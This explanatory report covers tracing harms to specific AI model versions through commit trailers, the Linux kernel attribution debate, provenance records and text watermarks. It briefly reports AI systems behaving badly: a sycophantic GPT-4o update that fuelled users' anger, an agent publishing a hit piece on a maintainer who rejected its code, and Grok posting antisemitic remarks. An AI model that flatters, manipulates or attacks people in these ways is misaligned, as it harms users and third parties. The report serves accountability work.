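# Attributing downstream harms to the specific model version that caused them

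## What it takes to link a harm to a model version

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write news articles, reviews, essays and software. Model attribution is the attempt to identify which model wrote a given piece of text or code. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) say in *Who's Behind the Text?* that when harmful or misleading content appears, knowing that a machine wrote it is often not enough, because an investigator may need to trace the model or the company that provides it.

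The person harmed has the strongest reason to find out which model version was responsible, but is often badly placed to do so. For example, a login function in an open-source library, a package of code that anyone may build into their own software, might accept an empty password for accounts that never set one. If an intruder uses this flaw to copy customer records from a shop that uses the library, the shop's owner can read the function and see which contributor's account added it, but has no access to the conversation in which a model may have written it.

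Suppose an article on a small website falsely accuses a named accountant of stealing from clients and supports the accusation with false quotations. The site names no author, and its owner does not answer letters. The accountant's only evidence is the web page.

Both cases are hypothetical. The shop owner and the accountant are third parties, meaning they neither used nor developed the model. A journalist, a court or the library's maintainer would be in the same position. Third parties have the artifact, the finished text or code that did the harm. They need to know which model version wrote it and, separately, whether that version caused the harm.

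### How a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula for the probability of token i:

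P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance of being drawn at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and 62% at 2.

The scores come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so two versions with different weights will usually favour somewhat different words. This difference makes it possible to attribute text to a version. But an artifact is only one sample of what a version could write. The same version, given the same request twice, may write the login function once with the flaw and once without it, and two different versions may write the same function. The scores also vary slightly between identical requests, because a provider's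 computers process many requests together and route them to different chips. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks, the probabilities it returned fluctuated around an average.

### The levels of an answer

"Which AI wrote this?" has answers at several levels of precision, and they are useful to different people.

| Level | Example of an answer | Who could use it |
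|---|---|---|
| AI or human | A language model wrote it | A maintainer whose project restricts AI-written code |
| Developer | Anthropic | The accountant's lawyer, deciding whom to write to |
| Model family | Claude Opus | A researcher comparing product lines |
| Model version | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anyone else with code from the same release to check |

Identifying the exact model version that wrote a text is much harder than identifying its developer. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 developers, then asked five strong models to name the writer of each text without a list of candidates. The best of the five, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 60% of the texts, the right family for 41% and the exact version for 11%. For texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, it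 named the right developer almost every time. For models released in 2026, it named the exact version for only one of 1,792 texts, and its usual mistake was to name an older model from the same company. This limits attribution in practice because third parties are most likely to ask about recent versions.

Published accuracy figures are easy to misread for this reason. Ko and colleagues, for instance, define the task as naming the model family, and their GPT family runs from GPT-3 to GPT-6. A system that answers "GPT" for texts from models released years apart would be scored as fully accurate, but the shop owner still would not know which release to worry about.

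### A fault in one update

Tracing a harm to its cause can require identifying the model version as well as the developer, because a fault can be limited to a single release. OpenAI has documented one such fault that lasted less than a week.

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists among the effects "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

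Suppose that ChatGPT helped someone write a furious public letter about a neighbour that week, and encouraged their anger. If the conversation took place on 26 April, the update is an obvious candidate cause. On 23 or 30 April, the model was also called GPT-4o but had different weights, so OpenAI's admission would not apply. On the morning of Monday 28 April, at least some users still had the faulty weights, but with a corrected system prompt. OpenAI had released five major updates under the name GPT-4o since the previous May and did not proactively announce this one, so an outsider who recorded only "GPT-4o" at the time would not have recorded enough to identify the version. Even if the version is known, OpenAI's account describes a tendency across many conversations. It makes the update a more likely cause of the letter, but does not rule out that the older version would have led to the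 same letter.

How the fault got through also matters to third parties. In the last stage of training, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights towards answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI had added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It initially thought that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it.

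Those ratings came from users judging the responses they received, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". If users' ratings can mislead about what is good for the users themselves, they can hardly reflect what happens to someone else. The accountant never saw the chat and couldn't rate it, while the person who requested the article may well have been delighted with it. A programmer who asks for a login function will rate it when it runs, perhaps months before anyone discovers that it accepts an empty password. The developer learns of harm to people outside the conversation only if someone outside it reports the harm, and a report that doesn't name the model version is hard to match to a release.

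### What can change while the version stays the same

Strictly speaking, a version is one release with its own weights. Some developers make versions easy to identify. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, every model ID in the company's API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model, refers to one fixed set of weights, and new weights get a new ID. Some shorter names for older models are an exception, since they point to the most recent snapshot. Anthropic adds that the software around the weights, including the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, can still change, which occasionally produces minor differences in behaviour.

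These differences can affect the quality of a model's output. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, telling the model to keep its final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task required more detail. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the line, combined with other prompt changes, hurt the quality of code from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both versions of Opus. The company removed the line on 20 April. Customers who used the same versions through the API never had the problem. If the login function dates from 18 April, "Opus 4.7 wrote it" could be true and still omit the decisive factor, the system prompt. Settings also matter. For about a month that spring, Claude Code ran Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at a lower default level of reasoning effort,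 so they thought less before answering.

Other changes go unannounced. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models, every hour for more than four months, looking for shifts in the probabilities of the next token. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. Nearly all the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to share details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, so some of the 37 changes may not have involved a new model version.

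Finally, one product may serve several model versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that the model depends on the user's plan and chosen level of thinking, and that the "Latest" option moves to a newer model when one arrives. Subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro switch automatically to a GPT-5.6 model. Even a website owner who admits in good faith to having used ChatGPT may therefore not know which version it was.

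### Producing and causing

A version produced an artifact if it wrote the part that did the harm. For the purpose of blaming a version, it caused the harm if another version or a person given the same task would probably not have done the same. Producing the artifact and causing the harm have to be proved separately.

Suppose the shop owner obtains the full chat, and it establishes that a particular version wrote the login function. If most other models, and a fair number of human programmers, would have made the same mistake in response to the same request, the choice of version made little difference, and the remedy is to change how people review such code. If the other models' code would almost always have rejected the empty password, the version looks much more like the cause. An investigator can estimate how often each model writes the flaw by running it on the same request.

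The user plays a larger part in the case of the defamatory article. Someone who asks for an article accusing an accountant of theft has supplied the aim and can use any version that complies. But if most versions would have refused, the one that complied made a difference. It then makes sense to hold both the user and the version responsible, since blaming one does not reduce the blame on the other.

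In 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Its anonymous operator later came forward. According to Shambaugh's post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, the operator had switched among models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent was doing. In the post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the piece without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it by hand. He made these estimates without knowing which model version wrote the piece. Much of his explanation rests on a file of instructions that gave the agent its personality, with lines such as "Don't stand down". Another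 model with the same file might have behaved no better, but nobody has shown whether that is true. The operator's story is also unverified.

Developers also distinguish between a model and its system prompt when explaining harms. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported that the company traced them to an update that had brought obsolete instructions back into use and was live for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying model. That may be right, but a company has an interest in protecting its model's reputation, and the explanation doesn't establish whether a different model would have resisted the same instructions.

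### Error rates and lists of candidates

Most evidence about who wrote an artifact comes from tests that are sometimes wrong. A test's false-positive rate is the share of artifacts from other sources that it wrongly assigns to a given source. This rate can be very low when the test only has to distinguish AI from human writing. Desai and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon misclassified one of 9,687 human-written English documents as AI-written. The rate was 0.5% on 812 news articles published after the model's release, although some of those articles may have been AI-written.

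Even when a test has a low false-positive rate, the reliability of a positive result depends on the base rate, the share of artifacts that come from the source. Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of the articles that one version writes and wrongly assigns 1% of all other articles to it. If the version wrote 200 of 10,000 articles, the test will pick out 180 correctly and 98 by mistake, so a positive result is right about 65% of the time. If the version wrote only 20 of the 10,000, the test will pick out 18 correctly and about 100 by mistake, so a positive result is right about 15% of the time. Investigators will seldom know the true base rate, but other evidence can change their estimate of whether the version wrote a given article. Sometimes that evidence is decisive, as when the version came out after the article appeared and so cannot have written it.

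The list of candidates matters as much. Closed-set attribution always picks a source from a fixed list, while open-set attribution allows that the true source may not be on it. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, compared the two using books written by ten models, with an average length of about 49,000 words. With plenty of training examples, four established methods scored between 0.94 and 0.96 out of 1 when the true author was among the models they had trained on. The same methods scored between 0.28 and 0.49 when the true author was left out of training and the right response was to name none of the candidates.

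Real artifacts pose the open-set problem: the accountant cannot list every model that the website's owner might have used, and text from an unlisted model may still be attributed to a listed one. In the same experiments, several methods also tended to confuse models from the same family, for instance by attributing a book by GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.1. With an error like that, the accountant's lawyer would have the right company but the wrong version.

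## Reading the provenance records attached to code

Programmers usually keep their code in a version-control system, most often Git, which stores each change with its date, its author and a short message. Git calls a stored change a commit. The history of an open-source library is public, so the shop owner can find out who changed the login function and when. If a coding tool signed the change, the commit may include the tool's name.

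This kind of signature is a provenance record, a statement of which tool or model made an artifact that is stored with or beside it. The accountant has no comparable record, because web pages seldom come with an edit history.

### From the fix back to the flaw

The search starts with the fix for the vulnerability. A maintainer who learns of a vulnerability normally publishes a corrected version and an advisory, which is a public notice describing the problem. The advisory often links to the commit that fixed it. The shop owner can compare the file before and after that commit to see which lines the maintainer thought were wrong.

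The shop owner then runs `git blame` on the file as it stood just before the fix. The command lists the commit that last changed each line. The fix for the login flaw adds a missing check for empty passwords, so there is no faulty line to trace. The shop owner has to pick the lines where the check should have been, such as the one that compares the typed password with the stored one.

The commit that last changed a line may not be the one that created it. If a contributor re-indented the whole file in May, `git blame` will list the May commit for lines that date from February. Git has options to ignore spacing changes and to follow lines that were moved. Where these fail, the shop owner can run the command again on the file as it stood before May, and keep going back until they reach the commit that introduced the login function.

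That commit may show in several places that an AI tool was involved. The author's account may belong to a bot, or the author's email address may belong to a tool's developer. The commit message may mention a tool or end with a commit trailer, a structured line such as `Co-authored-by` or `Assisted-by`. On GitHub, a site that hosts code, contributors often propose several commits together in a pull request, and its description may name a tool that the commits don't mention.

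A marked commit may have changed the function without introducing the flaw. An investigator can test this directly by building the library as it stood just before and just after the commit, and trying to log in to each build with an empty password. If both builds accept it, the flaw is older than the commit, and the tool may have only renamed a variable.

Sometimes two commits share responsibility for a harm. Suppose a model wrote a login function that didn't check for missing passwords, which did no harm because every account had one. A year later, another contributor added Google sign-in, which created accounts without passwords. Running `git blame` on the login function still leads to the older commit, although the library was safe until the newer one. The older commit's trailer might correctly identify the model version that wrote the function, but the version that wrote the Google sign-in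 might deserve more of the blame.

### What the marks name

Researchers use the same marks to study coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs tests with little human input. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) searched 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories for the work of five agents. They recognised Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules by the accounts these agents commit from, and Claude Code by the trailer `Co-Authored-By: Claude`. They left out OpenAI's Codex because these methods do not identify its commits.

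Most marks name a tool but not the model version, which the shop owner needs. The table compares them with two formats that can record the version: the trailer that the Linux kernel project adopted in early 2026, and a proposed standard called Agent Trace.

| Record | Example | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Author account | `cursoragent` | A tool |
| Co-author trailer | `Co-Authored-By: Claude` | A brand, and so probably a developer |
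| Linux kernel trailer, original form | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus` | A tool and a model version |
| Linux kernel trailer, shortened form | `Assisted-by: LLM` | Only that a language model helped |
| Agent Trace record | `anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101` | A developer and a dated model version |

A tool's name may not identify the model's developer. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, can run models from several companies, as can other harnesses (programs that connect a model to a programmer's files). A `Co-Authored-By: Claude` line with no version number points to Anthropic but could refer to any version of Claude.

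The commit's date helps narrow down the model version. If the login function was committed in March 2026 and the trailer names Claude, the shop owner can rule out every Claude model released after March. Several older models will usually remain, because AI developers keep selling old versions alongside new ones.

### What an Agent Trace record contains

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification for recording which parts of a project came from AI. The company published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments, and any tool may adopt it. A record is a small structured file with these fields:

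| Field | Contents | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | The version of the specification, a unique identifier and the time of recording | Yes |
| `vcs` | The version-control system and the revision, such as a Git commit | No |
| `tool` | The coding tool's name and version, such as Cursor 2.4.0 | No |
| `path` | The location of a file within the project | Yes |
| `url` | A web address for looking up the conversation that produced the code | No |
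| `related` | Links to the session or the prompt | No |
| `start_line`, `end_line` | The range of lines that came from the conversation | Yes |
| `content_hash` | A short code computed from those lines | No |
| `type` | Human, AI, mixed or unknown | Only where the record describes a contributor |
| `model_id` | The model's developer and name | No |
| `metadata` | Anything else, such as a confidence score | No |

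With a complete record, the shop owner's search is short. The shop owner runs `git blame` to find the commit that last changed, say, line 50 of the login file, then opens the record for that commit and file and reads the `model_id` for the range that contains line 50. The line numbers refer to the file as it was at that commit, so they stay correct even if the file changes later.

One record can name several models. In the specification's main example, a single Cursor conversation contributed to two files, with Claude Opus 4.5 responsible for lines in one and GPT-4o for lines in the other. Each range of lines within a conversation can also have its own contributor, for when one agent hands work to another. A commit trailer covers the whole commit, so it can't show which model contributed which lines.

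The timestamp and the tool's version are useful too. Unlike the model's name, a timestamp would show, for instance, whether the login function dates from the few days in April 2026 when Claude Code had a faulty system prompt.

The content hash lets an investigator recognise code that has moved. The same lines always produce the same hash, so if a contributor moves the login function to another file, the hash still matches. Changing even one character will almost certainly change the hash, and so will automatic reformatting, unless the tool ignores spacing when computing it. The specification doesn't say whether it should. Its sample metadata lists Prettier, a program that reformats code, so Cursor evidently expects reformatting to be common.

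The "mixed" type covers both human-edited AI output and AI-edited human code, which are very different for the shop owner. A model may have written the login function and a programmer deleted the check for empty passwords, or a programmer may have written it without the check and asked a model to tidy the variable names. The record would give the same type and `model_id` in both cases. It also wouldn't show what the model had originally written, so the shop owner would need the conversation. The `url` field may link to it, but the specification doesn't require tools to let outsiders read it.

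A larger weakness is that the model, tool and commit fields are optional. The smallest valid record in the specification's appendix marks lines 1 to 50 of a file as written by AI but omits all three. A tool could therefore comply with the standard and leave the shop owner knowing only that AI was involved. The draft is also inconsistent. Its schema, the formal definition of a valid record, accepts only two-part version numbers, such as 1.0, but both of the draft's complete examples use 0.1.0, so a strict checker would reject them.

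Cursor deliberately leaves open where tools store the records, which could be in local files, a database or Git notes (comments attached to commits). The location determines whether a third party can see them. If the records are in a company's database or on a contributor's laptop, someone who downloads the library gets none of them. Git notes are only a little better, because Git doesn't fetch them by default when someone copies a repository.

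The specification also has no rule for rebases and merges. A rebase replays a series of commits on top of newer code and gives each one a new identifier, so a record made earlier refers to a commit that is no longer in the project's history. The shop owner would run `git blame`, get the new identifier and find no record for it. Cursor expects tools to handle this differently and says their choices may shape later versions of the specification. One partial solution the specification mentions is Jujutsu, a newer version-control system that gives each change an identifier that survives a rebase. When an agent writes a script that writes code, the specification says tools should attribute the code to the agent, but leaves the method to them.

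### The Linux kernel stops asking for the version

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most web servers and every Android phone, is the most prominent project to have asked contributors for the exact model version. Its developers send changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, and maintainers of different parts of the kernel decide what to accept. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merged a document on AI tools into version 7.0 on 10 February 2026, according to the file's *History log*. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* told contributors to add a trailer in the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION`, followed by the names of any specialised analysis tools. Its example was `Claude:claude-3-opus`. A companion document warned that leaving out the trailer might delay a patch.

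Less than five months later, on 1 July, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (Brauner, 2026) proposed replacing the agent and version with the single word "LLM". Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, objected that the project's history had begun to work like "a free advertising platform for a bunch of AI companies". He could not see what anyone would do with the details, and thought most people outside the core contributors would not disclose their AI use anyway. He would have preferred to drop the requirement, but accepted that the short form would still alert reviewers who wanted to take extra care.

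Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, answered the question about purpose the same day. In *Re: coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, Corbet (2026) recalled two reasons from the original discussions for recording the model. If a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, the project could find the commits that might be tainted. If a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security flaw, the project could find and check the commits made with it.

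The security reason applies to the shop owner's problem. Suppose researchers discovered that one version regularly writes code that doesn't check for empty passwords. With the original trailer, anyone could search a project's history for that version's name and review those commits before an intruder found the next flaw. With the short form, they could only search for every commit that any language model helped with.

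Corbet would not guess whether this would ever prove useful. He counted only 706 commits with the trailer in the first release candidate of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. A search for a faulty version's commits would have missed any that contributors had not marked. An incomplete list could still help maintainers find some flawed functions before intruders do, provided nobody assumes the unlisted commits are safe.

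On 2 July another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed removing the requirement in a patch titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, opposed this. In a message that Stoakes (2026) quotes in the same thread, he said he wanted to know that a language model was involved so that he could review the patch accordingly, and that the tag was already useful for many patches in his areas. He didn't mind which model it was, and suggested that anyone worried about advertising "make up a name".

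Theodore Ts'o, a veteran kernel developer, pointed out that some contributors can't name the model version they used because they work at companies with unreleased models whose names are not public. He added that the harness was starting to matter as well as the model. Carvalho Chehab (2026), whose reply includes Ts'o's message, saw no more reason to record a language model than a compiler or a search engine, and cared only whether the patch was good. Hildenbrand (2026) found the trailer of little help in daily work because he didn't know how a contributor had used a model even when it was present, or whether they had used one at all when it was missing.

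Most of these arguments concern what a maintainer needs on the day a patch arrives. A reviewer who is about to read every line can manage without the model version, and might learn more from knowing whether the model wrote the code or only the tests. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another developer, suggested recording this in a trailer that lists uses such as "design, codegen, tests". But someone tracing a flaw two years later can't ask the contributor as part of a review, and the version is the detail most likely to lead them to other affected code.

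Several reviewers supported Brauner's proposal. Its final wording, in Brauner's patch, is that naming models adds "little or no useful information". When Corbet (2026) posted it again on 22 July, he was still unsure that there was a consensus. He also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the trailers from patches before accepting them. A contributor could therefore have followed the rule exactly, and the trailer could still be missing from the kernel's history. An outsider who suspected this could compare the commit with the original email, which would normally survive in the public mailing-list archive.

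By August 2026, the Linux kernel documentation for the next release gave the short form, `Assisted-by: LLM`. Changes accepted in late July normally wait for the following development cycle, so the new wording will probably first appear in Linux 7.3. Layton (2026) noted in July that the project's patch-checking script still flagged the shorter trailer after the project had decided on it.

On 8 October about 30 senior developers met in Prague for the annual Maintainers Summit and agreed to drop the trailer. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives the figures behind the decision, from the news site LWN. About 10% of changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle (1,884 of 18,533) carried the trailer. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed at the summit that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some had never read the rule, and others kept quiet partly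 because they feared a backlash.

The share of marked changes had roughly doubled since July. That may reflect better compliance after the argument or more use of AI, and the counts don't show which. Airlie's guess was about people rather than patches, so it doesn't give the share of AI-assisted changes that went unmarked. But if contributors had used language models for even half of the changes, they would have marked only about one in five of those AI-assisted changes.

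Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, posted a patch on 9 October to remove the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that Kroah-Hartman now agreed with removing it. Laurent Pinchart argued that the project should still set clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Torvalds replied that contributors must understand their code whatever tools they use, and sarcastically suggested that Pinchart give up compilers too. Levin's patch was still awaiting a merge on 16 October, although *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) described it as seemingly certain to proceed.

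Some disclosure would remain. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in July that a separate document on generated content also asks contributors to disclose their tools, and Levin's patch does not change that document. Summit participants suggested that contributors describe their use of AI in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, complains that when defects appear, nobody will be able to tell readily whether they came from AI-written code. One search of the kernel's history would no longer find every marked commit. Cover letters stay in the mailing-list archive, but a tracer would have to find the right email for each commit and then read a free-form paragraph that may not mention the model.

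### Counting the flaws that AI tools introduced

Researchers at Georgia Tech's SSLab have automated much of the shop owner's search. Their *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of vulnerabilities that AI coding tools introduced into software. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means letting a model write software with little human checking.

The radar's software starts with advisories from public databases and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw, either through links in the US National Vulnerability Database or by searching GitHub. It then runs a version of `git blame` on the files that matter for security and checks the commits this turns up for the signatures of 40 AI tools. It filters out ordinary automation, such as bots that update dependencies.

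In the last check, a language model examines the fix to identify the vulnerability's type and cause, then judges whether each signed commit introduced the flaw. If every signed commit looks unrelated or unlikely, the researchers leave the vulnerability out. Vibe Security Radar's account of its methods acknowledges that `git blame` can pick the wrong commit and that the model can misjudge borderline cases. Still, the check removes an obvious source of error, because the flaw would otherwise be attributed to a tool that had merely edited the same file.

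Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reported 74 confirmed cases, including 6 disclosed in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The radar's own page, which covers cases up to 24 March, lists 78, including 43 of high or critical severity.

One entry, CVE-2026-31998, closely resembles the login flaw. Two releases of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents, could restrict access to a list of approved users, but if the list was empty, they let in people they should have refused. The entry lists the exact OpenClaw releases affected but gives the origin of the code only as "Claude Code". Someone checking other software for the same mistake would not learn from it which version of Claude to look for.

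The radar also does not test whether the tool made a difference. Its last check determines only whether a signed commit introduced the flaw, not whether another model or a human programmer would have made the same mistake.

The confirmed cases are a small part of the total. The researchers scanned 46,831 advisories but found a fix for only 24% of them, about 11,200, and could not start the search for the rest. Among those with a fix, the radar can detect only code that a tool had signed.

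Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, told Infosecurity Magazine that the real number was probably five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700 cases across open-source software. Zhao's main example was OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on vibe coding. Its developers had removed most traces of AI tools, so the team could confirm only around 20 cases. OpenClaw shows that a project can hide most of its AI-written flaws from this method. The estimate is still informed guesswork, because the example does not show how many of the 300 advisories concern AI-written code, and few projects use AI so heavily.

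Claude Code appeared more often than any other tool, mostly because, in Zhao's words, it "always leaves a signature". Copilot's inline suggestions, which complete a programmer's line as they type, leave none. This difference can distort comparisons. Suppose two tools each introduce 100 vulnerabilities, but one signs 90% of its commits and the other signs 10%. The radar could find up to 90 flaws from the first tool and 10 from the second, which would make the first look nine times as dangerous.

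Popularity has a similar effect. Zhao said that Claude Code accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub the month before. In Horikawa and colleagues' sample, it accounted for about 83% of the recent commits that carried a recognised agent's signature. Claude Code would head the list even if its code were as safe as the other tools' code. Dividing each tool's flaws by its signed commits would give a fairer comparison, but it would still assume that a tool's signed commits are like its unsigned ones.

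Counts like these also create a bad incentive. A company embarrassed by its position could quickly improve it by turning off its signatures, which would make its code harder to trace but no safer.

### How records go missing

Many records never exist because someone changed a setting. As Horikawa and colleagues describe, Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text they like, so its standard signature isn't always present. Cursor lets users and administrators turn its trailer off. If the library's main contributors all worked for one firm whose administrator had disabled the trailer, the shop owner would find no marks in any of their commits.

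Most people never change default settings, so defaults affect provenance records more than the available options do. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's widely used editor, the default for naming Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Two contributors who used Copilot in the same way a few weeks apart could have left different records without choosing to. A rise in commits naming Copilot after such a change is weak evidence that people are using AI more.

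A record can also disappear when a project accepts the code. Many projects squash each pull request, combining all its commits into one. If an agent wrote three commits and a person wrote two, including the one with the faulty line, the combined commit may carry the agent's trailer or no trailer. `git blame` can then no longer show which of the five commits a line came from. The original commits may survive on the pull request's GitHub page, so the shop owner has good reason to check there before trusting the combined one.

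Copying code breaks the link to its source completely. When a programmer asks a chatbot for a login function and pastes the answer into an editor, the programmer makes the commit and no tool signs it. The same happens when somebody copies a function from another project. Even if the original commit had a perfect record, the function's history in the new project begins with the person who pasted it. The shop owner could search public code for the same function and may find an earlier copy with its history intact.

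People also remove provenance records deliberately, as happened at OpenClaw and when the kernel maintainer stripped trailers. They may not be trying to conceal anything, since several kernel developers objected to trailers as advertising. Anyone can delete a trailer or type a false one.

### How often people disclose

Nobody has measured how much AI-written code in open-source software is disclosed, because that would require knowing how much code AI wrote. The available figures measure how often a mark appears. In the kernel, where a rule told contributors to add the mark, it appeared on about 5% of changes in the first 7.2 release candidate and 10% in the 7.3 cycle. In Horikawa and colleagues' sample, about 6% of commits between June 2025 and August 2026 carried the signature of one of the five agents. The sample included only projects that had received at least one pull request from an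 agent, so the share across all of GitHub could well be different.

Researchers can also overlook marks that are present. AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that many studies of coding agents rely on, labels some pull requests as human. Other researchers searched 6,618 of these for the names and signatures of agents and found some in 5.0%, or about 330. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that a "human" label should mean only that nobody has recognised any evidence of an agent. For the same reason, the shop owner should search the pull request, the branch name and the commit messages before deciding that a change has no mark.

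Even a thorough search can end in disagreement. One proposed change to an open-source media player altered 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and none of its commits carried an agent's signature. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said that AI had only completed lines as they typed. That kind of help leaves no record, and nobody can tell from the project's history who was right.

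## Testing text for a watermark

The accountant's web page has no commit history, but its wording may contain evidence of where it came from. Several developers now add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, to the text their models write. Readers can't notice it, but software can detect it using the key, a secret number that determines the pattern. Unlike a commit trailer, a watermark stays with the words when someone copies and pastes them.

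### Writing and detecting a green list

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed one of the best-known designs in 2023, and Adobe describes it in a post on its Experience League site. The watermarking software acts after the model has scored the possible next tokens and before the random draw. It repeats four steps for every token:

1. It combines the key with the text just before the new token, often only the last token, and uses the result to start a random-number generator. The same key and the same preceding text always give the same result.
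2. It uses the generator to divide the model's vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random, as usual.

Suppose a model has written "The accountant's reply was" and the next word is equally likely to be "short" or "brief". If only "short" is green, a bonus of 2 raises its probability from 50% to 88% at a temperature of 1. The lists change with the preceding text, so "brief" may be favored in the next sentence, and no word appears suspiciously often across the whole article.

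The detector doesn't need the model or the prompt. It uses the key to rebuild the lists for each position in the text and counts how many tokens were green. In text that someone wrote without the key, each token has a chance γ of being green, so the count should be close to γT, where T is the number of tokens. The detector measures how far the actual count, g, exceeds this:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

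The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. For a text of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25, chance would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 90, then z = (90 − 50) / 6.1, or about 6.5. Text without the watermark would score that high less than once in a billion times. The calculation treats every token as independent evidence, so a well-designed detector counts a repeated phrase only once.

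A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% reports a watermark whenever z is above 2.33. If 45% of the tokens are green, as in the example, longer texts pass this threshold more easily. A text of 25 tokens scores about 2.3 on average, and one of 800 tokens scores about 13. Doubling the average score takes four times as much text.

### Google's tournament

A green list makes the model more likely to choose some words, which could harm the writing. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, is designed to avoid this by changing only the source of the randomness. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says Claude uses a version of the same method, and traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

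SynthID-Text chooses each token by holding a tournament. The software draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter more than once. In each round, the key and the last few tokens of the text determine a digit, 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher digit from each pair, choosing at random if the digits are equal. The winners go on to another round with new digits, and the last one left becomes the next token.

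Suppose the software draws "short", "brief", "short" and "curt". In the first round "short" has a 0 and the other two words have a 1, so "brief" and "curt" each beat a "short". In the second round "brief" has a 1 and "curt" has a 0, so the model writes "brief".

The detector computes the same digits for the words that appear in the text and averages them. In ordinary text the average should be about 0.5, because each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In watermarked text it is higher, because words with a 1 tend to win. For one round, the expected average is:

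0.5 + (1 − C) / 4

Here C is the probability that two candidates drawn at random are the same word. If the model chooses between two equally likely words, C is 0.5 and the expected average is 0.625. If one word has a 99% probability, C is about 0.98 and the expected average is only 0.505, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

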